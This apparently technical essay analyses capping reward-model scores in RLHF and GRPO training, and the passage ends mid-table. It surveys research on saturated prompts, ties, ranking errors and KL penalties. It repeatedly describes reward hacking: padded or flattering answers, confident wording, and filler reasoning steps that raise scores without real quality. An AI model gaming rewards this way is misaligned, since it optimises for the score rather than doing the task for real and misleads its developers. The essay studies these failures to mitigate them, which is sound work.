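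On the text datasets, a short supervised phase before reinforcement learning helped, while higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for randomness didn't. On NarrativeQA, supervised training on 1 percent of the inputs for 40 percent of the usual steps was enough for later reinforcement learning to reach 96 percent of the reward it reached after the full supervised phase. The same remedy wouldn't help with a prompt saturated at a ceiling, because it works by making better-rewarded answers likely, and once the policy is at the ceiling no answer earns more.

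The stalled prompts in these experiments still had reward to gain, whereas a policy whose answers all reach the cap has already maximised the capped score. The vanishing gradient that the theorem describes is intended in that case. It becomes a problem if answers at the cap still vary in true quality, because training can no longer improve them.

The 2024 experiments used small models and no rewards learned from human feedback. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the usual RLHF setting and proved that the minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows as the variance of the reward shrinks, in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. This limit applies to true quality as well as to the proxy score, however accurately the reward model ranks answers.

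The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, as the policy and a strong existing reward model as a stand-in for true quality. One of the rewards tested was this "true" reward with its values squeezed together but their order intact, so it ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of 0.111. Five ordinary reward models ranked only 59 to 66 percent of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly, but had variances of 0.314 to 0.630. The perfectly accurate reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones. Across all the rewards tested, variance at the start correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the training reward after one epoch and at 0.83 with the gain in true quality.

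Higher reward variance sped up learning, but in longer runs against an ordinary reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking. A cap slows learning somewhat but limits what the policy can gain from errors in high scores. It also loses more information than the evenly squeezed reward did. The training algorithm in these runs subtracted a baseline without dividing by the standard deviation. Adding that division would largely undo an even squeeze, but no rescaling can separate answers that a cap has given the same score.

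### What still moves the policy

When every answer to a prompt scores c, the objective for that prompt becomes c − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). The KL penalty is the only force left, and it pulls the policy back towards the reference model. If the reference model often falls short of the ceiling, this drift brings back lower-scoring answers, and the reward signal returns with them. Training settles where the two forces balance. Rearranging the formula for the capped optimum π_c gives

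min(r(y), c) − β · log(π_c(y) / π_ref(y)) = β · log Z_c.

The right-hand side is the same for every answer, so the reward after the KL penalty is constant at the optimum. Its covariance with s(y) is therefore zero.

The KL penalty's pull toward the reference model can be very weak or absent. He and colleagues set its coefficient β to 0, so in their runs a GRPO group whose answers all received the same score contributed nothing to the update.

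The effect of the KL penalty also depends on where the program applies it. *DeepSeekMath* adds the KL term to the loss, where it keeps its weight β. If a developer instead subtracts it from the reward before GRPO standardises the group, answers tied at the ceiling differ only in their KL penalties, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels β. The advantages are then the same whether β is 0.1 or 0.001, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that programs add to avoid dividing by zero. On saturated prompts, even a weak penalty would therefore push the policy towards the reference model at full strength.

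Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, measured this kind of cancellation with a different leftover term. Language-model agents worked on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, and earned 10 for success, 0 for failure, and a small bonus when their predictions of their next observation improved. When all attempts in a group failed, the main reward tied and most of the remaining differences came from the bonus. The largest advantages were around 7 to 9 whether the bonus weight was 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01. In all three runs, the success rate ended at 1 percent or less, while the agents became very good at predicting what they would see. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level of training without the bonus.

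Those groups tied at the bottom of the reward scale, but the algebra is the same at the top. A developer who adds a small bonus for brevity or formatting to a capped score should therefore expect the bonus to dominate the learning signal on saturated prompts. This may happen even when the bonus is itself near its maximum. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* that a reward close to its upper limit keeps substantial influence after standardisation as long as it still varies within groups.

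Near-ties in the main score also cause trouble. If seven answers of eight reach the ceiling and one falls short, GRPO gives the seven +0.38 and the other −2.65, whether the shortfall is 0.8 or 0.001, though a shortfall of 0.001 is almost certainly noise in the reward model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame this effect for the reward hacking they observed in image generation, where reward models often give similar images tightly clustered scores. Dividing by the small standard deviation turned trivial gaps into large advantages, and scores kept rising while images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark. A hard ceiling prevents this amplification among answers above c, because their gaps are exactly zero, but not among answers just below it. Smooth ceilings leave small gaps everywhere.

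PPO behaves differently from GRPO because its baseline comes from a critic instead of the other answers in a group. If every answer to a prompt scores 5 after capping and the critic predicts 4.8, each sampled answer gets an advantage of about +0.2, where GRPO would give exactly zero. In the simplest case, the critic's error doesn't bias the average update, because a constant times E[s(y)] is still zero. It does add noise, because each batch makes the sampled answers more likely at the expense of the rest. The error shrinks as the critic learns that everything scores 5.

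Two features of real PPO runs can turn critic error into a systematic bias in the updates. First, PPO usually estimates a token's advantage partly from how the critic's prediction changes after that token. If the critic wrongly predicts more reward after one phrase than after another, training favours that phrase even though both lead to a score of 5. Second, PPO clips the probability ratio. Han and Hu show that when these ratios are truncated or clipped, the weighted directions no longer average to zero, and adding a constant to the reward can change the expected update. A fully tied GRPO group also avoids this problem, because each answer's advantage is zero before any weighting.

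Unlike GRPO, PPO preserves the size of a shortfall. With a ceiling of 5 and an accurate critic, an answer scoring 4.2 on a saturated prompt gets an advantage of about −0.8, and one scoring 4.999 gets about −0.001. Many PPO implementations also standardise advantages, but over the whole batch, so small critic errors on saturated prompts stay small as long as other prompts still produce large differences. If most of the batch is saturated, dividing by its small standard deviation magnifies critic errors much as GRPO magnifies small gaps between scores.

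### Training on problems the model already solves

In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested saturation directly by training only on problems the model could already solve. They sampled eight answers to each mathematics problem and kept it only if all eight were correct. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for two epochs, with a group size of eight and β = 0.001, and averaged the results over eight benchmarks covering mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following.

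The rewards in this study were binary correctness checks, not capped reward model scores, so the results show how ties affect GRPO but don't measure the effect of a cap. Every answer that earned the maximum reward here had the right final answer, whereas a wrong answer that exploits a reward model can also reach its ceiling.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
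| Plain GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Two deliberately wrong solutions per group | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| Correct solutions with the final answer replaced by a wrong one | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Reward model score added | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| Two zeros added to the group's rewards | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Three zeros added to the group's rewards | 30.7 | 35.9 |

Plain GRPO gained 0.8 points on the smaller model and 3.0 on the larger. The selection of problems probably explains why it gained anything. A model that solves a problem 95 percent of the time has a 66 percent chance of getting all eight answers right and passing the filter, but each later group of eight still has a 34 percent chance of containing a failure.

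Adding wrong solutions worked best. Yang and colleagues asked the policy itself to solve each problem as a student with a plausible misconception would, and used these solutions for two of the eight answers in each saturated group. Over three random seeds on the 1.7B model, this method averaged 32.0, compared with 29.4 for plain GRPO. When saturated problems made up only 40 percent of the training data, it raised the average from 38.0 to 39.8.

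Restoring variance wasn't enough by itself. Replacing only the final answers in correct solutions gave the groups just as much contrast in reward, but both models did worse than under plain GRPO. Training was now penalising sound reasoning because of the wrong number at the end.

The reward model scores had a nominal weight of 0.5 against the correctness check. When every answer in a group is correct, the correctness rewards tie and the weight cancels, so the reward model alone determines the advantages. This is nearly the opposite of capping, because it separates answers that had tied at the maximum. Adding the scores raised the 4B model's average by 1.5 points over plain GRPO. The 1.7B model's result of 29.6 is within the range of plain GRPO's three seeds (28.9 to 29.7), so it isn't evidence of a gain. The value of separating tied answers depends on how reliable the reward model's distinctions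 are.

Zero-padding adds imaginary rewards of 0 to the group before computing the mean and standard deviation. When every real answer reaches the ceiling, each gets the same positive advantage, +0.47 with two zeros and +0.97 with eight. The 4B model did worse with zero-padding than with plain GRPO at every setting tried. The covariance argument suggests that this is because, on a problem the policy always solves, equal advantages produce an expected update of zero, and larger ones only add more sampling noise.

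He and colleagues had better results with a similar method, which adds imaginary rewards below 1 to all-correct groups. When they applied it only to those groups, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 58.6 to 60.8 percent over five seeds. Their problems were harder for their models, which may explain the better results. If the policy sometimes fails a problem, a bonus given only to all-correct groups favours correct answers on average, but this effect fades as failures become rare.

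Another approach is to make the policy's answers more varied. In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated half of each group normally. They began the other half normally too, but then picked each token with equal probability from a short list of likely candidates. Qwen3-4B trained this way on the MATH dataset scored 41.7 percent on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 26.6 percent after plain GRPO. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their saturated problems, it helped the 1.7B model but left the 4B model about two points below plain GRPO on average. Variety creates a signal only if some of the unusual answers get a lower reward, since eight different answers with the same reward still have zero advantage.

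Under a capped reward model, adding deliberately bad answers to saturated groups would probably also restore a learning signal. But every answer at the ceiling would get the same positive advantage, so training would make all of them more likely, including any exploits.

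## What is lost when good answers tie

A cap gives every answer above the ceiling the same reward, so training can't use the reward model's ranking of those answers. How much is lost depends on how accurate that ranking is. Researchers agree that errors in ranking the top answers do the most damage. Zhang and colleagues try to make that ranking more accurate, while Fu and colleagues limit how much the highest scores count.

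### Why the ranking of the best answers matters

Zhang and colleagues start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Let R be the true quality of an answer drawn from the reference model, and f(R) the score that the reward model gives it. Their Proposition 1 gives the average true quality of the optimal policy's answers as

E[R · exp(f(R)/β)] / E[exp(f(R)/β)].

This is a weighted average over the reference model's answers, in which the weights grow exponentially with the score, deserved or not. Replacing the first R with F(R), the share of reference answers that this answer beats, gives the win rate against the reference model. The KL divergence depends only on the scores:

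E[(f(R)/β) · exp(f(R)/β)] / E[exp(f(R)/β)] − log E[exp(f(R)/β)].

Theorem 1 adds two assumptions. First, true quality is uniform between 0 and 1, so an answer of quality 0.8 beats 80 percent of the reference model's answers. Second, the reward model may give scores to the wrong answers, but the overall distribution of scores stays uniform too. The KL divergence then depends only on β, whatever mistakes the reward model makes, and the win rate is

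∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · exp(u/β) du / (β(exp(1/β) − 1)),

where f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the answer that scores u. At β = 0.037, an answer that scores 1 gets about 15 times the weight of one that scores 0.9, and about 740,000 times the weight of one that scores 0.5, so mistakes in the middle of the range hardly matter.

This is why a reward model can do well by ranking only the top 10 percent of answers correctly. If it ranks the other 90 percent in reverse, the formula gives the policy a win rate of 90.9 percent at a KL divergence of 2.3 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural), compared with 96.3 percent for a perfect reward model. At 2.9 nats the gap almost closes, with win rates of 97.4 and 98.0 percent. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the lowest possible win rate when the reward model ranks a given top share correctly. Once that share reaches about 40 percent, this minimum is close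 to the optimum.

A cap breaks the second assumption of Theorem 1. With a ceiling at 0.9, the top tenth of answers all score 0.9, so the scores are no longer uniform and the KL divergence changes. Proposition 1 still applies, with min(f(R), c) in place of f(R). Both results assume the score depends only on true quality, but a real reward model may give two equally good answers different scores because one is longer or better formatted.

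### Rubrics that break ties

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics, each a list of yes-or-no criteria written for one prompt. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Rubric scores have a natural maximum, so good answers often tie even without a cap.

One of their medical prompts describes a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a blood clot in the cavernous sinus, behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 compare the answers and refine the rubric. The new rubric required a mention of urgent imaging, which only one answer included, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

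They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on rubrics refined in several ways. "Good" pairs of answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "diverse" answers from 16 strong models. GPT-4.1 judged the trained policies against Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family. The accuracy columns show how often the rubric ranked a pair of answers in the same order as GPT-4.1. High-reward pairs came from the stronger model and low-reward pairs from the untrained policy.

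| Rubric | High-reward accuracy | Low-reward accuracy | Health win rate | Finance win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt only | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

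The untrained policy won 10.8 percent of comparisons in health and 5.8 percent in finance. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics refined with a single pair peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained on rubrics refined with diverse answers did not decline until late in training.

The most informative comparison is between one good pair and one great pair. The great pair gave higher accuracy on strong answers and lower accuracy on weak ones, and the policy trained on it did better, as the theory predicts. But the best policies came from the last rubric in the table, which was slightly less accurate on strong answers than the one before it. To isolate the effect of the example answers, the researchers used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results. The win rates therefore measure agreement with GPT-4.1. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark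 with rubrics written by physicians, the score rose from 0.300 with the initial rubric to 0.351 with the last one.

The accuracy figures count ties as errors, so a rubric that gave all strong answers the same score would get 0 percent. The first rubric's 40.3 percent thus doesn't mean that it ranked strong answers worse than a coin flip would. The figures therefore don't separate the benefit of breaking ties from the benefit of correcting wrong rankings. None of the runs compared an unreliable ranking with a deliberate tie.

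The remedy also does not carry over easily to learned reward models, the kind that developers usually cap. Zhang and colleagues trained one on pairs of the policy's own answers, and the resulting policy won 26.8 percent of health comparisons. Training the reward model on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead lowered the win rate to 22.4 percent. Using both kinds of pairs raised the win rate to 30.7 percent but did not change the HealthBench score, which suggests that the reward model had learned surface features that appeal to the judge. Zhang and colleagues used only 5,000 pairs of each kind, and note that other teams have succeeded with up to 20 million.

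### Evidence against trusting high scores

Fu and colleagues' calibration result suggests that less is lost when high-scoring answers tie. The reward model's scores imply a probability that the policy's answer beats a reference answer. Above about 0.8, that probability matched the verdicts of the judge, DeepSeek-V3, less closely. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score gap of only about 1.4, so calibration worsens well before scores look extreme.

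Poor calibration is limited evidence for a cap. A reward model that predicts a 95 percent chance of winning when the real chance is 85 percent is overconfident, but it may still rank answers correctly. Win rates are averages over many answers, so they don't show whether the reward model confuses good answers with excellent ones or overrates a few terrible ones. The reward model in this experiment was small and agreed with only about 70 percent of held-out preferences. A stronger one might stay calibrated for longer.

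Rubrics can also fail at high scores. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which shares some authors with *Chasing the Tail*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. Every 25 training steps, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the grading model had newly marked as satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader on medical questions, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent, so later gains in reward were less likely to be real. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

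The rubric score wasn't a good guide to quality even when the grading was accurate. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three strong judges preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, so the policy could raise its score by adding material. Mahmoud and colleagues present this explanation as plausible but not proven. A finer rubric of the same kind would break more ties, but possibly in favour of longer, less accurate answers.

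### A ceiling at the 90th percentile

Theorem 1's uniform model allows a direct comparison between ranking good answers and tying them. With the ceiling at 0.9, a tenth of the reference model's answers reach it on every prompt. As β approaches zero, the capped policy concentrates on that tenth, and its KL divergence approaches log 10, or about 2.3 nats. If those answers are in fact the best tenth, their average quality is 0.95, so the policy wins 95 percent of comparisons.

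Without a cap, a perfect reward model reaches 96.3 percent at the same divergence. Taking the best of 26 samples gives almost exactly this result, winning 26 times out of 27. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the formula log N − (N − 1)/N for the divergence, which is again 2.3 nats when N = 26. Uncapped training can also continue past this point towards 100 percent, while the capped policy stays at 95.

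The table adds three kinds of error. "Pushed to the limit" means that β approaches zero.

| How the reward model scores the top tenth | No cap, at 2.3 nats | No cap, pushed to the limit | Cap, pushed to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the correct order | 96.3% | 100% | 95% |
| In random order | 94.4% | 95% | 95% |
| In reverse order | 92.5% | 90% | 95% |
| Correctly, except that the worst 0.1% of all answers score highest | 93.7% | near 0% | 94.1% |

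The first three rows have the same capped result because the cap removes every difference between them. When the top tenth is in reverse order, the uncapped policy peaks at about 92.5 percent, then falls towards 90 percent as training favours the worst answers in that tenth. When the order is random, the uncapped policy gains nothing from choosing among the top answers, but doing so still increases its KL divergence.

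The last row, where a few terrible answers get the highest scores, is closest to ordinary reward hacking. At 2.3 nats the cap makes little difference. If training continues, the uncapped policy collapses onto the terrible answers, whereas under the cap they make up only 1 percent of the policy's output. Here the cap mainly protects against training for too long or with too weak a penalty.

As the KL penalty goes to zero, a tie beats a ranking exactly when the answers the reward model scores highest are worse than the average answer above the ceiling. At a fixed KL divergence, the ranking must do more than match that average to beat a tie, because following it uses up some of the divergence. Suppose the reward model orders the top tenth of answers correctly on some prompts and backwards on the others. At 2.3 nats, removing the cap helps only if the order is correct on more than about 65 percent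 of prompts, compared with 50 percent in the limit of zero penalty.

The exact threshold depends on the pattern of errors, but real reward models may not meet it. The ordinary reward models that Razin and colleagues tested in 2025 correctly ranked 59 to 66 percent of pairs of the policy's own answers. Those pairs included answers of all kinds, and two excellent answers are usually harder to tell apart.

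The best place for the ceiling is the point where the reward model's ranking stops being reliable. If the model reverses the order of the top tenth of answers, a ceiling at the 95th percentile keeps only the worse half of that tenth and gives a win rate of 92.5 percent. A ceiling at the 80th percentile lets in answers that the model had correctly ranked lower, and gives a win rate of 90 percent.

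Win rates can understate how much quality is lost when answers tie. If true quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, it averages 3.3 in the top tenth of answers and 7.9 in the top thousandth, while their win rates are 95 and 99.95 percent. For a task such as finding a proof, where the best answer may be worth far more than a good one, a cap that ties the two loses most of the possible gain. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects quantilizers and similar methods for a related reason, arguing that they restrict an agent's planning and execution everywhere, which significantly reduces performance.

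For some prompts, a tie is the correct score. A request to name any prime number below 20 has eight correct answers, and training a policy to prefer 17 has no benefit. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, tests this case with "Ties" questions, which have several correct answers. A reward model does well on them if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A score ceiling set between the two groups would remove the spread among correct answers and the loss of variety that comes with it.

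### Which reward errors a cap removes

The calculation so far compares finished policies. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study how reward errors affect the path that training takes. In the simplest version of their model, each answer has its own adjustable number, or logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. During training, the logit of an answer y changes at the rate

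π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where V is the policy's current average reward. An answer gains probability faster if it scores further above average, but also if it is already common. This leads Shang and colleagues to sort errors by their effect on true reward.

| Error | Usual effect without a cap | What a cap changes |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | Harmful: reward hacking | Removes the bad answer's lead if both reach the ceiling |
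| A bad answer scores above average but below the best one | Harmful: training can stall on it | Nothing, or makes the stall worse |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is below average | Benign, unless the answer is really the best | Nothing, if the ceiling is above the average |
| A very unlikely answer gets a wrong score | Benign for a limited time | Can extend that time if the score is too high |
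| A mediocre answer gets a low score | Can be beneficial: training avoids a detour | Nothing, if the low score is below the ceiling |

The last column applies their analysis to a cap, which they did not test. A cap deals best with the first error, but it leaves the exploit tied with the best answer. Under the formula, whichever of the two the policy gives more often at the start then gains faster, and its lead grows, even if it is the exploit. The KL penalty would pull the two back towards their original odds, but this part of the theory does not include one.

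A cap can do harm through the errors that stall training. Shang and colleagues proved that an answer with a mediocre reward can hold up training for an arbitrarily long time if it starts out much more likely than the best answer. In their simulations, the best answer earned 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy first concentrated on the mediocre answer. The variance of its rewards then collapsed, and the gradient collapsed with it. When the researchers introduced an error by lowering the mediocre answer's reward to −1, the policy went straight to the best answer.

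In this example, a ceiling of 0.9 would halve the gap between the mediocre answer and the best one, and so roughly double the time the policy needs to escape the mediocre answer. A ceiling of 0.8 would remove the gap, and the policy would stay there permanently because it would get no extra reward for leaving.

An experiment with a real language model shows the same problem. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, the partial reward could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. The all-or-nothing reward ties answers that follow one instruction with those that follow neither, but still scores answers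 that follow both higher. Capping the partial reward at 0.5 would instead tie answers that follow one instruction with those that follow both.

The theory covers a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a neural network. In the experiments, partial credit wasn't always harmful. Both rewards tended to work well when the model found the two instructions about equally easy, and in some cases where one was much harder, only the partial reward succeeded.

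Developers can't yet reliably predict which reward model errors will do damage. Shang and colleagues devised a version of ranking accuracy that ignores a mistake if the worse answers all score below the policy's average. They used 13 reward models to train each of four language models, and checked whether the measure predicted which reward models would improve true reward the most. It usually predicted this better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

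## Exploits that score at or just under the ceiling

A cap removes the reward for scoring above c, but the policy still earns more by bringing a weak answer up to c, and a trick can do that as well as a real improvement can. Suppose some feature, such as extra length, adds b points to any answer's score. Under a cap, an answer that would score s without the feature gains

min(s + b, c) − min(s, c)

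by having it. The gain is the full b if s is no higher than c − b, zero if s is already at c or above, and c − s in between. With a ceiling of 5 and a feature worth 1 point, an answer at 3 gains the whole point, an answer at 4.6 gains 0.4 and an answer at 5.5 gains nothing. The cap ends the reward for padding strong answers and leaves the reward for padding weak ones as it was.

The cap also has no effect early in training if nearly all the policy's answers still score below c. The policy then learns whatever raises the score, as fast as it would without a cap. Once most answers reach the ceiling, the reward no longer encourages padding but doesn't discourage it either, so only the KL penalty pushes the policy to pad less.

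A cap is therefore best suited to rare outliers, such as the keyword-stuffed slide about chips in aerospace. The reference model almost never writes such text, and the text's score is far above any honest answer's. But the reference model routinely produces length, formatting and flattery, and each adds a modest amount to the score, so they can raise an answer to the ceiling without producing a suspiciously high score.

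### A padded answer that scores 4.9

The earlier example had an ordinary answer, a good one and a rare exploit. We now add a padded answer, which is no better than the ordinary one but scores 4.9, and give it 0.02 of the ordinary answer's probability. At β = 0.2, the best policy is as follows.

| | Reference probability | Score | Share, no cap | Share, c = 5 | Share, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
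| Ordinary | 0.88 | 1 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Good | 0.0999 | 4 | near 0 | 5% | 83% |
| Padded | 0.02 | 4.9 | near 0 | 94% | 17% |
| Rare exploit | 0.0001 | 12 | nearly 100% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Without a cap, the rare exploit takes almost all the probability, so the padded answer hardly appears. A ceiling of 5 nearly eliminates the rare exploit, but the padded answer replaces it. A developer who looked only for bizarre, high-scoring text would miss the padded answer and conclude that the cap had worked.

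A stronger penalty helps less here than it did against the rare exploit. With c = 5, the padded answer scores only 0.9 points higher than the good one, but it starts out 200 times as common as the rare exploit. It becomes more common than the good answer at any β below about 0.56, compared with 0.145 for the rare exploit. Even at β = 1, it makes up 25 percent of responses.

With c = 4, the good answer and the padded one tie, so their odds stay at the reference model's 5 to 1. The padded answer still rises from 2 to 17 percent, the most the 1/q bound allows, because both answers take probability from the ordinary one. Lowering the ceiling to c = 2 barely helps, leaving the padded answer at about 16 percent. It returns to 2 percent only at c = 1, where all four answers tie and the reward has no effect.

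Replacing one exploit with another can still be an improvement. A padded answer may be tedious but usable, while the rare exploit it replaces could be gibberish. How much the replacement matters depends on how many points features like padding add and how bad the resulting answers are.

### What length, style and flattery are worth

In early work on this question, *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted the scores of 4,000 model outputs against their lengths and found a strong correlation. But longer answers may also be more complete or better written, so we can't infer from the correlation how many points length itself adds.

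Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, tried to isolate the effect of length by asking GPT-4o to make answers longer or shorter and change nothing else. The rewrites also fixed typos and tidied the formatting, so the researchers had each one rewritten again to reverse the change in length, then compared the two rewrites. In one example, a forum post about shooter games scored 0.117, the longer version scored 0.155, and the version shortened again scored 0.147. Only about a fifth of the gain disappeared with the extra length, and the rest presumably came from tidier writing. Across several leading reward models of the time, this method found much smaller length effects than simply comparing long and short answers did.

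Correcting spelling can raise a reward model's score substantially. Reber and colleagues added typos to about 30 percent of the words in some film reviews. One of these reviews scored −7.6 with the typos and −5.6 after a rewrite that corrected the spelling and changed little else. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, a two-point gap gives the corrected version an 88 percent chance of being preferred. Correct spelling is a real merit, but the score rose this much while the review's content stayed the same.

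RM-Bench tests whether style can outweigh substance by pairing a right answer with a wrong one and varying their length and formatting. In easy pairs the right answer has the more attractive style, in normal pairs the styles match, and in hard pairs the wrong answer has the more attractive style. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) report how often reward models score the right answer higher. The last column roughly estimates how many points style adds, as a share of the average score gap between a right and a wrong answer. The estimate assumes that these gaps follow a bell curve with the same spread in all three sets.

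| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Value of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 120% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 75% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 25% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 12% |

The first model weights good styling more heavily than correctness, while the last, trained on 40 million preference pairs, gives styling about an eighth of the weight it gives correctness. Better data has reduced this bias, though the benchmark covers only the styles its designers chose to vary.

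Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that other biases persist in recent reward models and the length bias has sometimes reversed. They tested five models on school mathematics problems, using correct answers of about 170 words and padded versions of about 480. An older DeBERTa-based model did no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones of normal length, but it usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models penalised padding so much that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Training a policy against those models would reward it for cutting useful explanation.

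Confident wording raises scores too. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer, five reward models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6 percent on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it expressed no doubt. A policy can therefore score higher by leaving out expressions of uncertainty, even when its answer is likely to be wrong.

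The flattery results are the most worrying for a cap. The researchers took questions where a reward model gave the right answer the top score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models then favoured the wrong answer 24 to 63 percent of the time. In those cases, agreement with the user outweighed the score gap between the right and wrong answers. Removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activations reduced the length and confidence biases, but for flattery it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

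The size of these effects in points varies between models, and a feature worth little on average can matter a lot on particular prompts. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) shows this with best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N answers. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at N = 512. One wrong answer to a laundry problem had four numbered steps, with two people's amounts confused halfway through. It scored 0.15, the highest of 1,000 answers to that question. A short correct answer to a different question scored 0.31 but ranked 976th for its own question.

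No single fixed ceiling works for both questions. Removing the laundry answer's lead would take a ceiling below 0.15, which would tie at least 976 of the 1,000 answers to the second question. A ceiling high enough to preserve differences on the second question would never affect the first. So the worst exploit on a prompt may score well under the cap even though it outscores every other answer to that prompt.

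### Empty steps in mathematics

The clearest documented case of an exploit that needed no extreme scores comes from training on math problems. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained the small model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO. A solution earned 5 points for a correct final answer, and a process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning, added up to 1 point for each step.

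To label the process reward model's training data, sample solutions were cut off after each step, and a larger language model tried to finish them eight times. A step was labelled correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. This may have taught the reward model to give high scores to steps that contribute nothing, since the larger model can still finish the solution after such a step.

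Asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, the trained policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Establish formula" and "Solve". The first five steps scored 0.93 to 0.98, though they contained no mathematics. Later steps were a single word or an emoji and scored 0.12 to 0.20, which still added to the total. The solution's return was 146.42, about 29 times the reward for a correct answer. Because no step can earn more than 1 point, the policy must have written more than 140 steps.

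Every individual score was already below a ceiling of 1, and a lower ceiling on each step wouldn't have fixed the problem. Under min(r, η), where η is the ceiling for a step, each extra step still earns something, so the policy can go on adding steps. Gao and colleagues instead use a rule they call Clip:

min(r − η, 0).

A step that scores above η now earns 0, and a step below it loses points. The following totals show the difference for an illustrative η of 0.5, when the policy adds 100 filler steps to the five-step solution from the example.

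| Reward per step | Five steps only | Plus 100 fillers scoring 0.9 | Plus 100 fillers scoring 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 4.78 | 94.78 | 24.78 |
| min(r, 0.5) | 2.5 | 52.5 | 22.5 |
| min(r − 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0 | −30 |

Subtracting η matters because the number of steps isn't fixed. If a reward model scores a whole answer once, subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change which answer is best. But when each step is scored and the policy can add steps, the constant determines whether an extra step raises the total reward. Under Clip, an extra step never raises the total. Filler that scores above η doesn't lower it either, so Clip removes the incentive to add such steps but creates no incentive to drop them.

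The second rule, Delta, rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score. The exceptions are the second-to-last step, which receives its full score, and the last step, which receives only the reward for a correct answer. If the steps before the last one score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, which add up to 0.9, the first step's score. The intermediate scores always cancel in this way, so the total stays the same however many steps the policy adds. The rewards from any later step onward add up to that step's own score, so they still provide information about each step for training.

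Gao and colleagues compared the rules on the MATH benchmark. Greedy accuracy is the model's accuracy when it always chooses the most likely next token, and sampling accuracy is its accuracy when it draws tokens at random according to its probabilities.

| Training reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampling accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correct final answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
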